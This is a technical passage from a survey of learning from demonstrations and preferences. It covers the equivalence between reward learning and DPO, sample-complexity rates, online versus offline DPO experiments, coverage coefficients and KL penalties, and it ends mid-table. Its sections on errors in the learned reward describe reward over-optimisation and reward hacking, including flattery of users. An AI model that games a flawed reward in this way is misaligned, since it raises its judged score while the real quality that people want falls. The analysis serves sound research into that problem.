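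The general proof has two steps. First, if the reward class consists exactly of the log-probabilities of the policies in Π, fitting the reward is the same problem as fitting the policy directly, so the best reward is log π̂, where π̂ is the policy that direct fitting finds. Second, reinforcement learning on this reward gives each response a probability proportional to e^(log π̂) = π̂, so it produces the same policy.

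Developers usually replace the entropy bonus with a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The direct route then becomes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses log π − log π_ref in place of r. If the reference policy gives A a probability of 20%, its odds are 1 to 4. The preferences multiply these odds by 3, making them 3 to 4, so both routes give A a probability of about 43%.

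The equivalence rests on these assumptions:

- The reward class and the policy class match, as described above.
- Both fits and the reinforcement learning reach their exact optimum.
- Reinforcement learning includes the entropy bonus or KL penalty, with the right weight.
- In the version with a reference policy, Π also contains the policies that would be best if there were no restriction to Π.

The dataset can be small and leave out most responses. People's preferences don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry formula either, as long as both routes use it for fitting.

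### The equivalence for demonstrations

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a similar result for demonstrations. It studies the imitation game with an entropy bonus of weight β. For each candidate reward r, let J*(r) be the highest average reward any policy can achieve, including the bonus, and call the policy that achieves it soft-optimal. Solving the game means finding the reward under which the expert's trajectories fall least short of J*(r). The alternative is to choose the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the expert's actions most probable, which is cloning restricted to soft-optimal policies.

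For any trajectory, the two objectives differ by one term:

[J*(r) − total reward on the trajectory] + luck = β × (log loss of the soft-optimal policy on the trajectory)

Luck is the sum of how much better each random event, including the draw of the starting state, turned out than its average. With unlimited data it averages to zero, so the two methods agree. With a finite number of demonstrations, they still agree if both the starting state and the transitions are deterministic. In text generation, the transitions are deterministic once the prompt is fixed.

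The equivalence fails when transitions are random. In the earlier two-lane problem, for instance, a learner trained with the game tries to reproduce a chance surplus of slow-lane demonstrations, while cloning uses only the actions and not the outcomes of the random events. But the game is a convex problem, whereas restricted cloning with random transitions generally isn't and so may be hard to solve. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm avoids both weaknesses.

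The luck term disappears if the candidate rewards are β times the log-probabilities of the policies in a class. The game over these rewards is then equivalent to ordinary cloning over that class, even with random transitions and few demonstrations. Learning a reward can therefore give a different result from cloning only if the reward class includes rewards that don't have this form.

Swamy and colleagues give a related example in which training on the model's own samples adds nothing. The method SPIN treats each demonstration as preferred to a response the model has just generated. In a version with a linear loss, each update raises the log-probability of the demonstration and lowers that of the model's own sample. The effect of lowering the sample's log-probability averages to zero because the model's probabilities always sum to 1, so the expected update is exactly that of supervised fine-tuning.

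### A rate of 1/n for linear rewards

Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning typically shrank as 1/√n and grew with the square of the horizon. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain a faster rate when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. If the expert is soft-optimal for some such reward and the transitions are deterministic, the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the learner's trajectories is of order

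D² ≈ d/n

apart from logarithms and a smaller term. The entropy weight β must be positive, and different weights on the features must lead to different behaviour. The theorem also needs n to exceed a threshold, though a version with larger constants avoids this.

If no reward in the class explains the expert, the KL divergence of the learner from the expert is at most on the order of the smallest achievable divergence plus a term that still shrinks as 1/n. With random transitions, an effective dimension replaces d and may be larger. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, in the deterministic case, no method can estimate the feature weights at a faster rate than theirs.

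The fast rate applies to the distance between trajectories, not to the performance gap. A soft-optimal expert chooses its actions stochastically, so Foster and colleagues' bound for stochastic experts applies. It turns D² ≈ d/n into a performance gap of order √(σ²·d/n) + R·d/n, again without logarithms. The first term still shrinks only as 1/√n unless the expert's random choices make no difference to its reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the learner only has to match the expert's average features and doesn't need to go through the trajectory distance.

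Cloning achieves the same d/n rate when the policy's log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of d features, so the rate alone doesn't favour either method. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, leaving computation aside, inverse reinforcement learning is preferable when a few features describe the reward but the policy is hard to describe directly, and cloning is preferable in the opposite case.

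### Simple rewards and complicated policies

The difference can be large. Suppose a maze has 500 cells, the learner knows the map, and the expert always takes a shortest path to a goal that the learner doesn't know. There are 4⁵⁰⁰ policies that pick one of four directions in each cell, so log|Π| is about 693. The reward depends only on which cell is the goal, so there are 500 candidate rewards, and log 500 is about 6.2. By the counting argument from the first section, a learner that considers only these rewards needs about 110 times fewer demonstrations for the same guarantee.

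Behavioural cloning would need equally few demonstrations if it chose only among the 500 shortest-path policies, one for each goal. The saving therefore comes from restricting the choice to those policies, not from reinforcement learning itself. Reinforcement learning only finds the shortest path once the learner has a candidate goal.

For many problems in computer science, checking a solution is easier than producing one. Swamy and colleagues call this a generation-verification gap, with the policy as the generator and the reward as the verifier. They trace the idea's use in imitation learning to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

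But the argument doesn't apply directly to language models, because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy. The two classes are then about the same size, so the counting argument gives no advantage to learning the reward. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that large neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when the network could represent both. Researchers have proposed several explanations, such as a bias of gradient descent towards simple solutions, but haven't settled on one.

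Their hypothesis is that fitting the reward selects from a set R_sim of simple rewards, and reinforcement learning then returns a policy that is soft-optimal for one of them. Let Π(R_sim) be the set of all such policies. The theorem behind the hypothesis is that if Π contains the soft-optimal policy for every reward in R_sim, then

fitting a reward in R_sim and optimising it = maximum likelihood over Π(R_sim)

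The proof is the same as the earlier one, applied to the smaller class. The log-probabilities of a soft-optimal policy equal its reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the policy and its reward fit the preferences equally well.

This condition is weaker than a full match between rewards and policies, since Π only has to be rich enough for the simple rewards. But the theorem doesn't prove that training finds a simple reward, or that doing so takes less data. Those parts of the hypothesis depend on how neural networks learn.

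DPO also fits a reward, but it doesn't benefit in the same way. Its reward is a sum of token log-probabilities, and each of these has to reflect everything that could follow the token. In the maze, the probability of turning left at the first junction depends on the whole route to the goal. Fitting this reward is as hard as fitting the policy, because the reward is computed from the policy by taking logarithms. Getting a policy from a simple reward, by contrast, requires planning.

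### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested their hypothesis on summaries of online forum posts, using Pythia language models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on human summaries, then used offline DPO to train the policy directly on about 93,000 human preferences between summaries. They trained the reward model on the same preferences, starting from the same fine-tuned network with one extra layer that outputs a score.

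For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them. The highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new preference pair. The policy generated all its summaries at the start of the round, so this was a simple form of online training. Both methods used the same DPO loss and settings, so a better optimisation algorithm for one of them can't explain a difference in results.

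The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to one written by a person, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
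| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes when both methods started from the fine-tuned model and took the same number of gradient steps. For the smaller model, a round of online DPO after offline DPO added 9.6 points, while a second pass over the original preferences added only 2.5. Neither used any new human data, so the reward model had captured information in the preferences that direct training had missed.

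With 600 test posts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 2 points, so small differences in the table, such as 60.8 against 59.4, could easily be due to chance. The advantage of online training is more convincing because it appeared at both sizes and in several variants. In the 2025 version of Swamy and colleagues' paper, a round of online DPO also improved on offline DPO when measured without GPT-4o, using the objective that combines the likelihood of the preferences with the KL penalty.

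The researchers looked for more direct evidence that judging summaries is easier than writing them. They had a reward model pick the best of up to 25 summaries written by a policy. For a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a much smaller reward model chose about as well as one of the policy's own size. For a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a larger reward model brought no clear improvement, whereas a larger policy did write better summaries. These results fit the hypothesis, although parameter count is only a rough measure of how complicated a task is.

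### Tasks designed to remove the advantage

If the hypothesis is right, online training should stop helping when the reward is as hard to learn as the policy. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction first by simplifying the policy and then by making the reward more complicated.

To test a simpler policy, they asked for two-word summaries of at most 5 tokens instead of 53. GPT-4o supplied the preferences because no human preferences existed for these summaries. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and running online DPO afterwards raised this to 23.2%. This 1.3-point gain is much smaller than the 9.6-point gain for full summaries.

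The change of labeller is unlikely to be the reason, because online DPO still helped when GPT-4o labelled full-length summaries. But two-word summaries also give the policy less to learn from in online training. The policy generated its 25 samples at a low temperature of 0.1, so many were probably identical, and the best and worst may have differed little. A lack of variety would reduce the benefit of online training even if judging summaries were still easier than writing them.

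The paper explains the choice of short outputs by pointing to the case H = 1, where a simple formula converts rewards into policies and back. However, a full summary also has H = 1 if the whole text counts as one action. Length changes the amount of search needed to find a good response, but not the formula.

The more complicated reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary that the model isn't given. A perfect reward model would have to encode the reference for every post, and a model that encoded the references could write them out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO after it scored 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO scored 0.358. Online training therefore lost its advantage here too, although there was still room to improve.

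This result also fits a more modest explanation, that optimising a reward helps only if the reward model is accurate. A reward model without access to the reference will often rank summaries wrongly. The experiment supports the view that the reward has to be learnable, but doesn't show that the benefit comes from the reward being simpler than the policy.

### Other explanations for the advantage

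Some researchers think a policy's own samples are valuable in themselves because they cover the responses the policy currently gives. These samples add no information about people's wishes, as the first section explained, but redundant examples can still make a good policy easier to find. Similarly, filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier even if the original clues already determine the answer.

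To test this, Swamy and colleagues added posts from the fine-tuning data, which nearly tripled the online training data. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. Adding more redundant samples hardly helped, though the first batch may already have provided most of the benefit.

Online DPO improves on offline DPO by about as much when the preference data is less varied, so its advantage can't come mostly from reward models making better use of varied data. The human preferences compared summaries from many different policies. Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs written only by the fine-tuned model and labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO then won 56.8% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 65.2%. This gain of 8.4 points is within sampling error of the 9.6-point gain with human preferences.

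The evidence on regularisation is less clear. DPO penalises moving away from the reference policy only on responses in the dataset, so an offline policy can drift towards responses that the data don't cover. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the difference, but note that adding an explicit KL penalty to offline DPO reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it, and that some successful methods have no such penalty. They also point out that their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This last argument is weak, because online DPO applies the regulariser to the policy's own responses, where it can do more to prevent drift.

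They couldn't rule out that reward models simply generalise better than policies. They compared three ways of predicting which summary people preferred, all starting from the same network, on new preference pairs from the same source. A likelihood of 0.5 means guessing.

| Predictor | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO policy, compared with its reference | 0.526 | 0.545 |
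| Policy without a reference | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The same ranking appeared when each predictor was used to choose the best of many new summaries. Swamy and colleagues see this as a consequence of their hypothesis, since the reward model has the simpler function to learn. But the ranking could also come from how the models compute their scores. A reward model scores a finished summary once, while a policy's score combines a separate probability for each token, and one design may be better suited to predicting preferences. This difference also means that the classes of reward models and policies in the experiments didn't match exactly, although the equivalence theorem requires them to.

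Their hypothesis also predicts that the advantage will disappear with enough human data. The 2025 version reports a roughly constant advantage of 10 to 12 points as the number of preferences varied up to the full dataset. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the dataset was still far too small to determine the policy. This is plausible, but it means the experiment couldn't have counted against the hypothesis.

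The experiments show fairly convincingly that online training can get more out of a fixed set of preferences. They are weaker evidence of why, since they cover one kind of writing and one family of small models, and nobody measured the complexity of the rewards and policies directly. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks that require long-range planning, but they didn't test any.

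### When the values of actions help

Foster and colleagues also vary the earlier two-step example so that learning which actions are good is provably easier than copying the expert. As before, the expert's first action comes from a secret half of N actions. The actions in this half lead to a good state, where every action earns 1. The others now lead to a bad state, where only a second secret half of the actions earns 1. In both the first state and the bad state, the expert chooses at random from the correct half.

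Suppose the expert also reports how much reward each action would lose if the expert took over afterwards. A learner that practises can make its first choice at random, which takes it to the bad state half the time. One visit reveals every correct action there. Seven episodes are enough to reach the bad state with 99% confidence, whatever N is, and the learner can then always earn the full reward.

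Adding the same reports to recorded demonstrations does not help. At the first step, every action has the same value, because the expert would still earn 1 from the bad state. In the good state, every action earns 1. The values differ only in the bad state, which the demonstrations never reach.

Practice without the reported values isn't enough either if the learner must return one of the candidate policies, each of which chooses at random from half of the actions. In the bad state, the learner learns only one correct action from each of the expert's answers, so it needs a number of episodes proportional to N to identify the right half. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order both for practice without values and for demonstrations with values. Earlier theory had shown only that AggreVaTe, a relative of DAgger that uses such values, is no worse than DAgger.

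As in the earlier example, the lower bound doesn't apply to a learner that can return any policy. Such a learner could ask the expert for an action once in the bad state and always repeat that action there, without knowing how the expert chooses among the correct actions.

### Learning what counts as a correct answer

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) build a theory around this idea in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. A mathematics question may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording, and a model needs to produce only one of them. They treat the whole answer as a single action, so H = 1. They assume that the rule for marking answers belongs to a small class R, but not that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small class Π. The demonstrator may therefore choose among the correct answers in any way.

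The number of possible demonstrators can be enormous even if there are few marking rules. Suppose there are two candidate rules, each of which accepts 10 answers to each of 1,000 questions. For each question, a demonstrator might choose uniformly from any non-empty subset of the accepted answers, which allows 1,023 possibilities. The natural logarithm of the number of such demonstrators is about 6,930 for each rule, while log|R|, where |R| is the number of rules, is 0.69.

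If the demonstrator is always correct, the new assumption is also strictly weaker than the old one. For every policy in Π, we can define a rule that accepts exactly the answers that policy might give. There are at most |Π| such rules, so a guarantee in terms of log|R| implies one in terms of log|Π|, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail under the new assumption. Suppose one candidate rule accepts only correct answers and the other accepts everything. A clone chosen from all the policies that either rule allows can fit the training data perfectly by repeating the recorded answers. The likelihood doesn't distinguish between the rules, so the clone may give any answer to a new question, even with more demonstrations. A learner that uses the rules directly can give an answer that both accept.

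Their own method makes one pass through the data and resembles an earlier algorithm by Syed and Schapire. A simple scheme shows how such a method can work when every demonstrated answer is correct:

1. Give each candidate rule a weight of 1.
2. For the next question, choose the answer with the most support, meaning the highest total weight of the rules that accept it.
3. Look at the demonstrated answer. Double the weight of every rule that accepts it but rejects the learner's answer, and set the weight to zero for every rule that does the opposite.
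4. Repeat for the remaining questions.

The learner's answer always has at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so step 3 never increases the total weight, which starts at |R|. The true rule's weight doubles whenever the learner is wrong and never falls. After k mistakes it is 2ᵏ, which can't exceed |R|. With 1,000 candidate rules, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, no matter how many questions it sees or how many correct answers each one has. On n questions, its error rate is at most log₂|R|/n.

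For demonstrators who sometimes make mistakes, Joshi and colleagues prove a gap to the demonstrator of order

√(Δ·log|R|/n) + log|R|/n

where Δ is how far the demonstrator's average reward falls below the best possible. With 1,000 rules, 1,000 demonstrations and Δ = 0.1, this is about 0.03, ignoring constants. If Δ = 0, it falls to about 0.007. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) studies learners that may give k answers to each question and succeed if any of them is correct. It includes a lower bound that depends on the size of the reward class.

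There is a saving only if the class of rules is smaller than the class of policies. Joshi and colleagues suggest a neural network as the marking rule, in which case log|R| grows with the number of parameters, just as log|Π| does for a policy. A marking network as large as the policy would therefore have an equally weak guarantee. Step 2 also requires searching all possible answers for the one with the most support. With a single learned rule, reinforcement learning does this search in the second stage of the reward route, so learning from few demonstrations may still require a lot of computation.

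## Errors in the learned reward

Reinforcement learning raises the learned reward whether or not the true reward also rises. Any loss of true reward depends on where the learned reward is wrong and how far optimisation moves the policy from the responses used to train the reward model.

### What a wrong reward costs

Let r̂ be the learned reward, and let Ĵ(π) be its expected total when π acts. The learner ends with policy π̂, and we compare it with π*, which can be the expert or any other policy. Adding and subtracting Ĵ(π*) and Ĵ(π̂) splits the gap into three parts:

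J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is how much the learned reward underrates π*. The second is the optimisation error, which is zero or negative if the learner has found the best policy for r̂. The third is how much the learned reward overrates the learner's policy.

Suppose r̂ is off by at most ε_r at every step of every possible trajectory. (In the imitation game, ε_r was the expert's remaining lead; here it is the error of the reward.) Replacing a reward with one that is within ε of it everywhere changes the value of any policy by at most ε, as *PoEM* (2026) notes. Over H steps, the first and last brackets are therefore at most ε_r·H each, and with exact optimisation

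J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2·ε_r·H

The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose the expert earns 1 per step and another policy earns 0.952. A learned reward that is 0.024 too low for the expert and 0.024 too high for the other policy gives both of them 0.976 per step. The learner may then choose the worse policy and earn 4.8 less than the expert over 100 steps.

In the 100-step example, the clone loses 4.9 points, so this bound guarantees a smaller loss only if ε_r is below about 0.024. On the 1,200-step drive, where the same clone loses 502 points, an ε_r of 0.2 would be enough. But the reward has to be this accurate everywhere, including on the verge, which is not in any of the demonstrations.

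A constant error in r̂ does no harm. If r̂ is too high by 0.5 at every step, the first bracket is −0.5H and the last is +0.5H, so they cancel.

### Small average errors can become large

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that a learned reward cannot realistically be guaranteed accurate on every response, and that the most one can expect from supervised learning is a small average error on responses like those in the training data. Optimisation then changes which responses the policy produces, favouring those with a high learned reward, including those whose reward is overestimated.

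*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case. A model gives a good answer 99.9% of the time and one of many bad answers 0.1% of the time. The true reward is 0 for the good answer and −1 for a bad one. An automated judge also gives the good answer 0. Suppose it gives every bad answer +1. Its mean squared error on the model's own answers is then only 0.004.

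Suppose we optimise the judge's score with a KL penalty of weight β. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r̂/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.1, the weight of the bad answers rises by a factor of 22,000 before rescaling, and they end up as 96% of the output. The judge's average score rises from 0.001 to 0.96, while the true average falls from −0.001 to −0.96.

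This is an extreme case of reward over-optimisation. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the true reward rose and then fell during training.

### The coverage coefficient

Let π_ref be the policy that wrote the training responses, usually the starting policy, and let ε_avg be the root-mean-square error of r̂ on its responses. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

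C(π) = E[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ], with the response y drawn from π

It equals 1 if π is the same as π_ref. If π always gives one response, which π_ref gives with probability p, it equals 1/p.

The average error of r̂ on π's responses is the sum of π(y)·|r̂(y) − r(y)| over all y. Each term is the product of √π_ref(y)·|r̂(y) − r(y)| and π(y)/√π_ref(y). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average error on π's responses ≤ √C(π)·ε_avg

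In the example with the judge, ε_avg is 0.063. A policy that gives only bad answers, in their original proportions, has C = 1,000, so the bound is √1,000 × 0.063 = 2, which is exactly how much the judge overrates a bad answer.

Applying this to the first and last brackets gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √C(π*)·ε_avg + √C(π̂)·ε_avg + optimisation error

Most remedies target the term with π̂, because C(π̂) depends on the policy that optimisation produces, whereas the data determine C(π*). The term with π* is harder to remove. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that every method with access only to the starting policy and the learned reward has a gap of at least ¼·√C(π*)·ε_avg on some problem.

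For long tasks, C compares the probabilities of whole trajectories. If π_ref takes the expert's action with probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps, C(π*) is 0.9⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000. With a probability of 0.999, it is only 1.1.

When every step has its own observed reward, theorists can often use a single-step ratio instead, which might be only 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 in the same task. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that good coverage of single steps isn't enough when people compare whole trajectories. On some problems the gap stays above a constant no matter how many comparisons there are, because a comparison doesn't show which steps made one trajectory better. The distinction disappears for text because the state at the last token contains all the earlier tokens.

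### What preferences reveal about a reward

Comparisons determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, because a constant added to all their rewards cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant also cancels in the decomposition, so not knowing it does no harm.

The size of the difference in reward between two options depends on the assumed choice model. If 75% of people prefer A to B, the difference is 1.1 under the Bradley–Terry model and 0.67 under a model based on the normal distribution. Both models rank A above B, but they can give different answers about which of two policies has the higher average reward. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can explain their choices.

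Large reward differences are also hard to measure. In the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better response 99.3% of the time if the difference is 5 and 99.8% if it is 6, so telling these apart takes many comparisons. In Zhan and colleagues' bound, the number of comparisons needed grows with κ², where κ is one over the slope of the choice curve at its flattest point over the range of possible differences. κ is about 5 if total rewards differ by at most 1, and about 150 if they differ by at most 5.

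### Limiting how far the policy moves

The simplest way to optimise a learned reward is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest r̂. This makes any response at most N times as likely as before, so C(π̂) ≤ N. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap is at most of order

R·C(π*)/N + √N·ε_avg

apart from a logarithm. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a good response is more likely to be among the candidates. The second grows, because an overrated one is too. With R = 1, C(π*) = 10 and ε_avg = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 at N = 100 and 0.33 at N = 1,000, ignoring constants. In the example with the judge, a bad answer is among 10 candidates 1% of the time and among 1,000 candidates 63% of the time, and the judge always picks it.

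Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern on grade-school maths problems with a general-purpose reward model. As N grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, although the learned reward of the chosen answers stayed high.

Reinforcement learning usually limits how far the policy moves from the starting policy by subtracting a KL penalty, weighted by β, from the learned reward r̂. The starting policy has zero penalty, so the optimised policy must gain at least enough expected learned reward to offset its own penalty. If r̂ lies between 0 and R, this gain is at most R, so the optimised policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is at most R/β.

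But a limit on the KL divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage. The policy that gives bad answers 96% of the time has a divergence of only 6.4, but its C is about 900. The table shows how the weight β affects the results on this prompt and a second one. On the second prompt, the starting policy gives the best answer 10% of the time, and the judge correctly rates that answer 1 point above the rest.

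| KL weight β | Bad answers on the first prompt | Best answer on the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.73% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 99.96% |

A strong penalty prevents the harm but also most of the improvement. Huang and colleagues analyse a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2 and so limits coverage directly. Under this penalty, the best policy's probability ratio grows linearly with r̂ rather than exponentially. With a weight of 0.1, the optimised policy gives a bad answer 1.1% of the time on the first prompt and the best answer every time on the second.

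With the right weight, this method's gap is of order √C(π*)·ε_avg, which matches the lower bound. Huang and colleagues implement the method without further training, by sampling responses from the starting policy and rejecting some of them. The ideal weight depends on C(π*) and ε_avg, which developers usually don't know, but for any fixed weight, drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee.

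The penalty also has to apply to the policy's own responses, as DPO's does not. Song and colleagues describe a starting policy that only ever gives two of three possible responses. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reward implied by the DPO policy is 0.01 too low for both. Each then keeps only e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its probability, and the other 9.5% goes to the third response, for which there are no data. They prove that DPO therefore needs data that cover every policy well, whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs good coverage only of policies within a limited divergence of the starting policy, provided that the learned reward is bounded.

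Their method, HyPO, is DPO with an added KL penalty, which is computed on the model's own unlabelled responses. The table compares HyPO with DPO on the summarisation task from the previous section, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
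| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

HyPO has no separate reward model, so its gains support the view that a better penalty explains part of online training's advantage. But these are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 2.5 points.

### Pessimistic rewards

A single comparison can make a policy that maximises the fitted reward choose a bad answer. Suppose thousands of comparisons are between a good answer and an average one, but only one is between the good answer and a bad one, which has a 25% chance of winning. If the bad answer wins, the fitted reward will place it far above the good answer, and the learner will always choose it. Zhu and colleagues prove that on a problem with four actions, the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an average gap of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons.

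One remedy is to keep every reward that fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one, then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value across those rewards. If a bad answer appears in only one comparison, many different rewards are consistent with that comparison, so the answer's worst-case value is very low.

Let Ĵ(π) be this lowest value for a policy π. If the true reward is among those kept, Ĵ(π) is never above J(π), so the last bracket of the decomposition is at most zero. With exact optimisation, the middle bracket is also at most zero. The gap is then at most the first bracket, which depends on how well the data cover π* and not on the policies the learner might choose. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, Zhu and colleagues obtain a gap of order √(d/n) from n comparisons, given good coverage of π*, and prove that no method can do better in general.

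Zhan and colleagues extend the approach to general reward classes. Because comparisons show only differences in reward, they score each policy by how much it improves on a reference policy. If the reference is the policy that produced the data, the learner does at least as well with high probability.

The computation is difficult because the learner has to search over policies and rewards together. Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a practical substitute. The chi-squared penalty is a better-founded substitute because it grows with C(π), and therefore with the possible size of the reward error.

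### Fresh labels

Penalties and pessimism keep the learner away from responses on which the reward may be wrong. Another option is to correct the reward on those responses with new labels. If people label the learner's current responses, the current policy replaces π_ref in the coverage formula, and C(π̂) returns to 1.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses this for DPO run in rounds. With n preferences on responses from a fixed policy, the error shrinks as √(C/n). A first batch of about C preferences is enough to find a policy with better coverage. That policy's responses make the next batch more informative, so the error falls much faster over the rounds. But each round needs new labels and another training run.

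Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which responses to label if there is only one round. For the KL-penalised objective, the gap between the best policy for the true reward and the learner's is at most

(1/2β) × coverage factor × variance of r̂ − r

where the variance is over the responses chosen for labelling. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between a response's probability under any of the policies that lie between the two optimised ones and its probability of being labelled. The bound contains the squared error, not its root, because the penalised objective is flat near its maximum.

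One method for keeping the coverage factor small uses the set of all rewards within a certain distance of the judge's score. For each response, it finds the highest probability that optimising any of these rewards could produce, and it chooses responses for labelling in proportion to that probability. In practice, it samples from a model optimised against the current judge and rejects common responses more often than rare ones.

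Suppose the 0.1% of bad answers consists of 100 different answers, and each label corrects the judge only on the labelled answer. With 71,000 labels on the original model's answers and β = 0.1, the optimised model still has a 95% chance of giving bad answers more than 70% of the time. With the new method, about 1,500 labels have a 95% chance of correcting the judge on all 100 answers. Both methods would need fewer labels if the judge generalised from one bad answer to similar ones.

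In tests on writing clinical notes and on flattery of the user, reward hacking persisted with labels on the original model's responses, but the new method reduced it. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume in their theory that the true reward is close to the judge's score, and they admit that one typically can't check this.

### When optimisation falls short

The middle bracket can be large even if the learned reward is perfect. Suppose a policy gives the best answer (reward 1) with probability 0.10, the second-best answer (reward 0.9) with probability 0.85, and a worthless answer (reward 0) with probability 0.05. Its average reward is 0.865. If each answer has its own adjustable score, a gradient step changes that score in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That product is 0.10 × 0.135 = 0.0135 for the best answer and 0.85 × 0.035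 = 0.030 for the second-best. The step raises the average reward but makes the best answer less likely.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call this coverage collapse. They prove that the best answer can become exponentially rare, even when the gradients are exact and the starting policy gives that answer at least one time in six. Training then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty to the starting policy doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to come close to the optimum.

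One solution is to strongly penalise moving away from a reference policy, but regularly replace that reference with the latest policy. Each round then makes a small, easy improvement, and these improvements add up. For models with fixed features, the amount of training this method needs provably depends on how well the starting policy covers the best answers.

However, this analysis assumes that the reward is correct. With a learned reward, each reset also lets the policy move further from the responses on which the reward is accurate, so resets may increase the last bracket while reducing the optimisation error.

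### Three ways to learn from edits

When someone corrects a writing assistant's draft, the result can be used as supervision, a preference or a reward. The edited text is a demonstration, the user prefers it to the draft, and the size of the edit measures how bad the draft was. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, prove a bound for each use, taking π* to be the best policy under a KL penalty.

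Let L be log|Π|, and let L_F be the logarithm of the number of candidate cost functions. Let γ be the smallest chance that a user turns a draft into the best possible text, and let D be the total variation distance between the starting policy and π*. The table omits constants.

| Use of the edit | Examples needed × (target gap)² | Gap that more data can't remove |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | L | (1 − γ)·D |
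| Preference (DPO) | C_pref·L/(β·s)² | None |
| Cost | L + C(π*)·d·L_F | None |

Here C_pref measures how well the data cover every policy in Π, s is the slope of the choice curve at its flattest, and d measures how complex the class of cost functions is. The cost method only needs the data to cover π* because it is pessimistic.

Fine-tuning on the edits has the simplest bound, but it copies their shortcomings. If D = 0.5 and users always have at least an 80% chance of producing the best text, the remaining gap is of order 0.1. If the chance can be as low as 10%, the gap is of order 0.45. Learning a cost is best when the cost function is simple, the data cover π* well and users' edits often fall short of the best text. But the cost bound also contains L, so it still depends on the size of the policy class even when the cost function is simple.

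Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods with simulated users: strong users, who corrected everything they disliked, and weak users, who corrected only some of it. The table gives the average size of a strong user's later edits, relative to the length of the text, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
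| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

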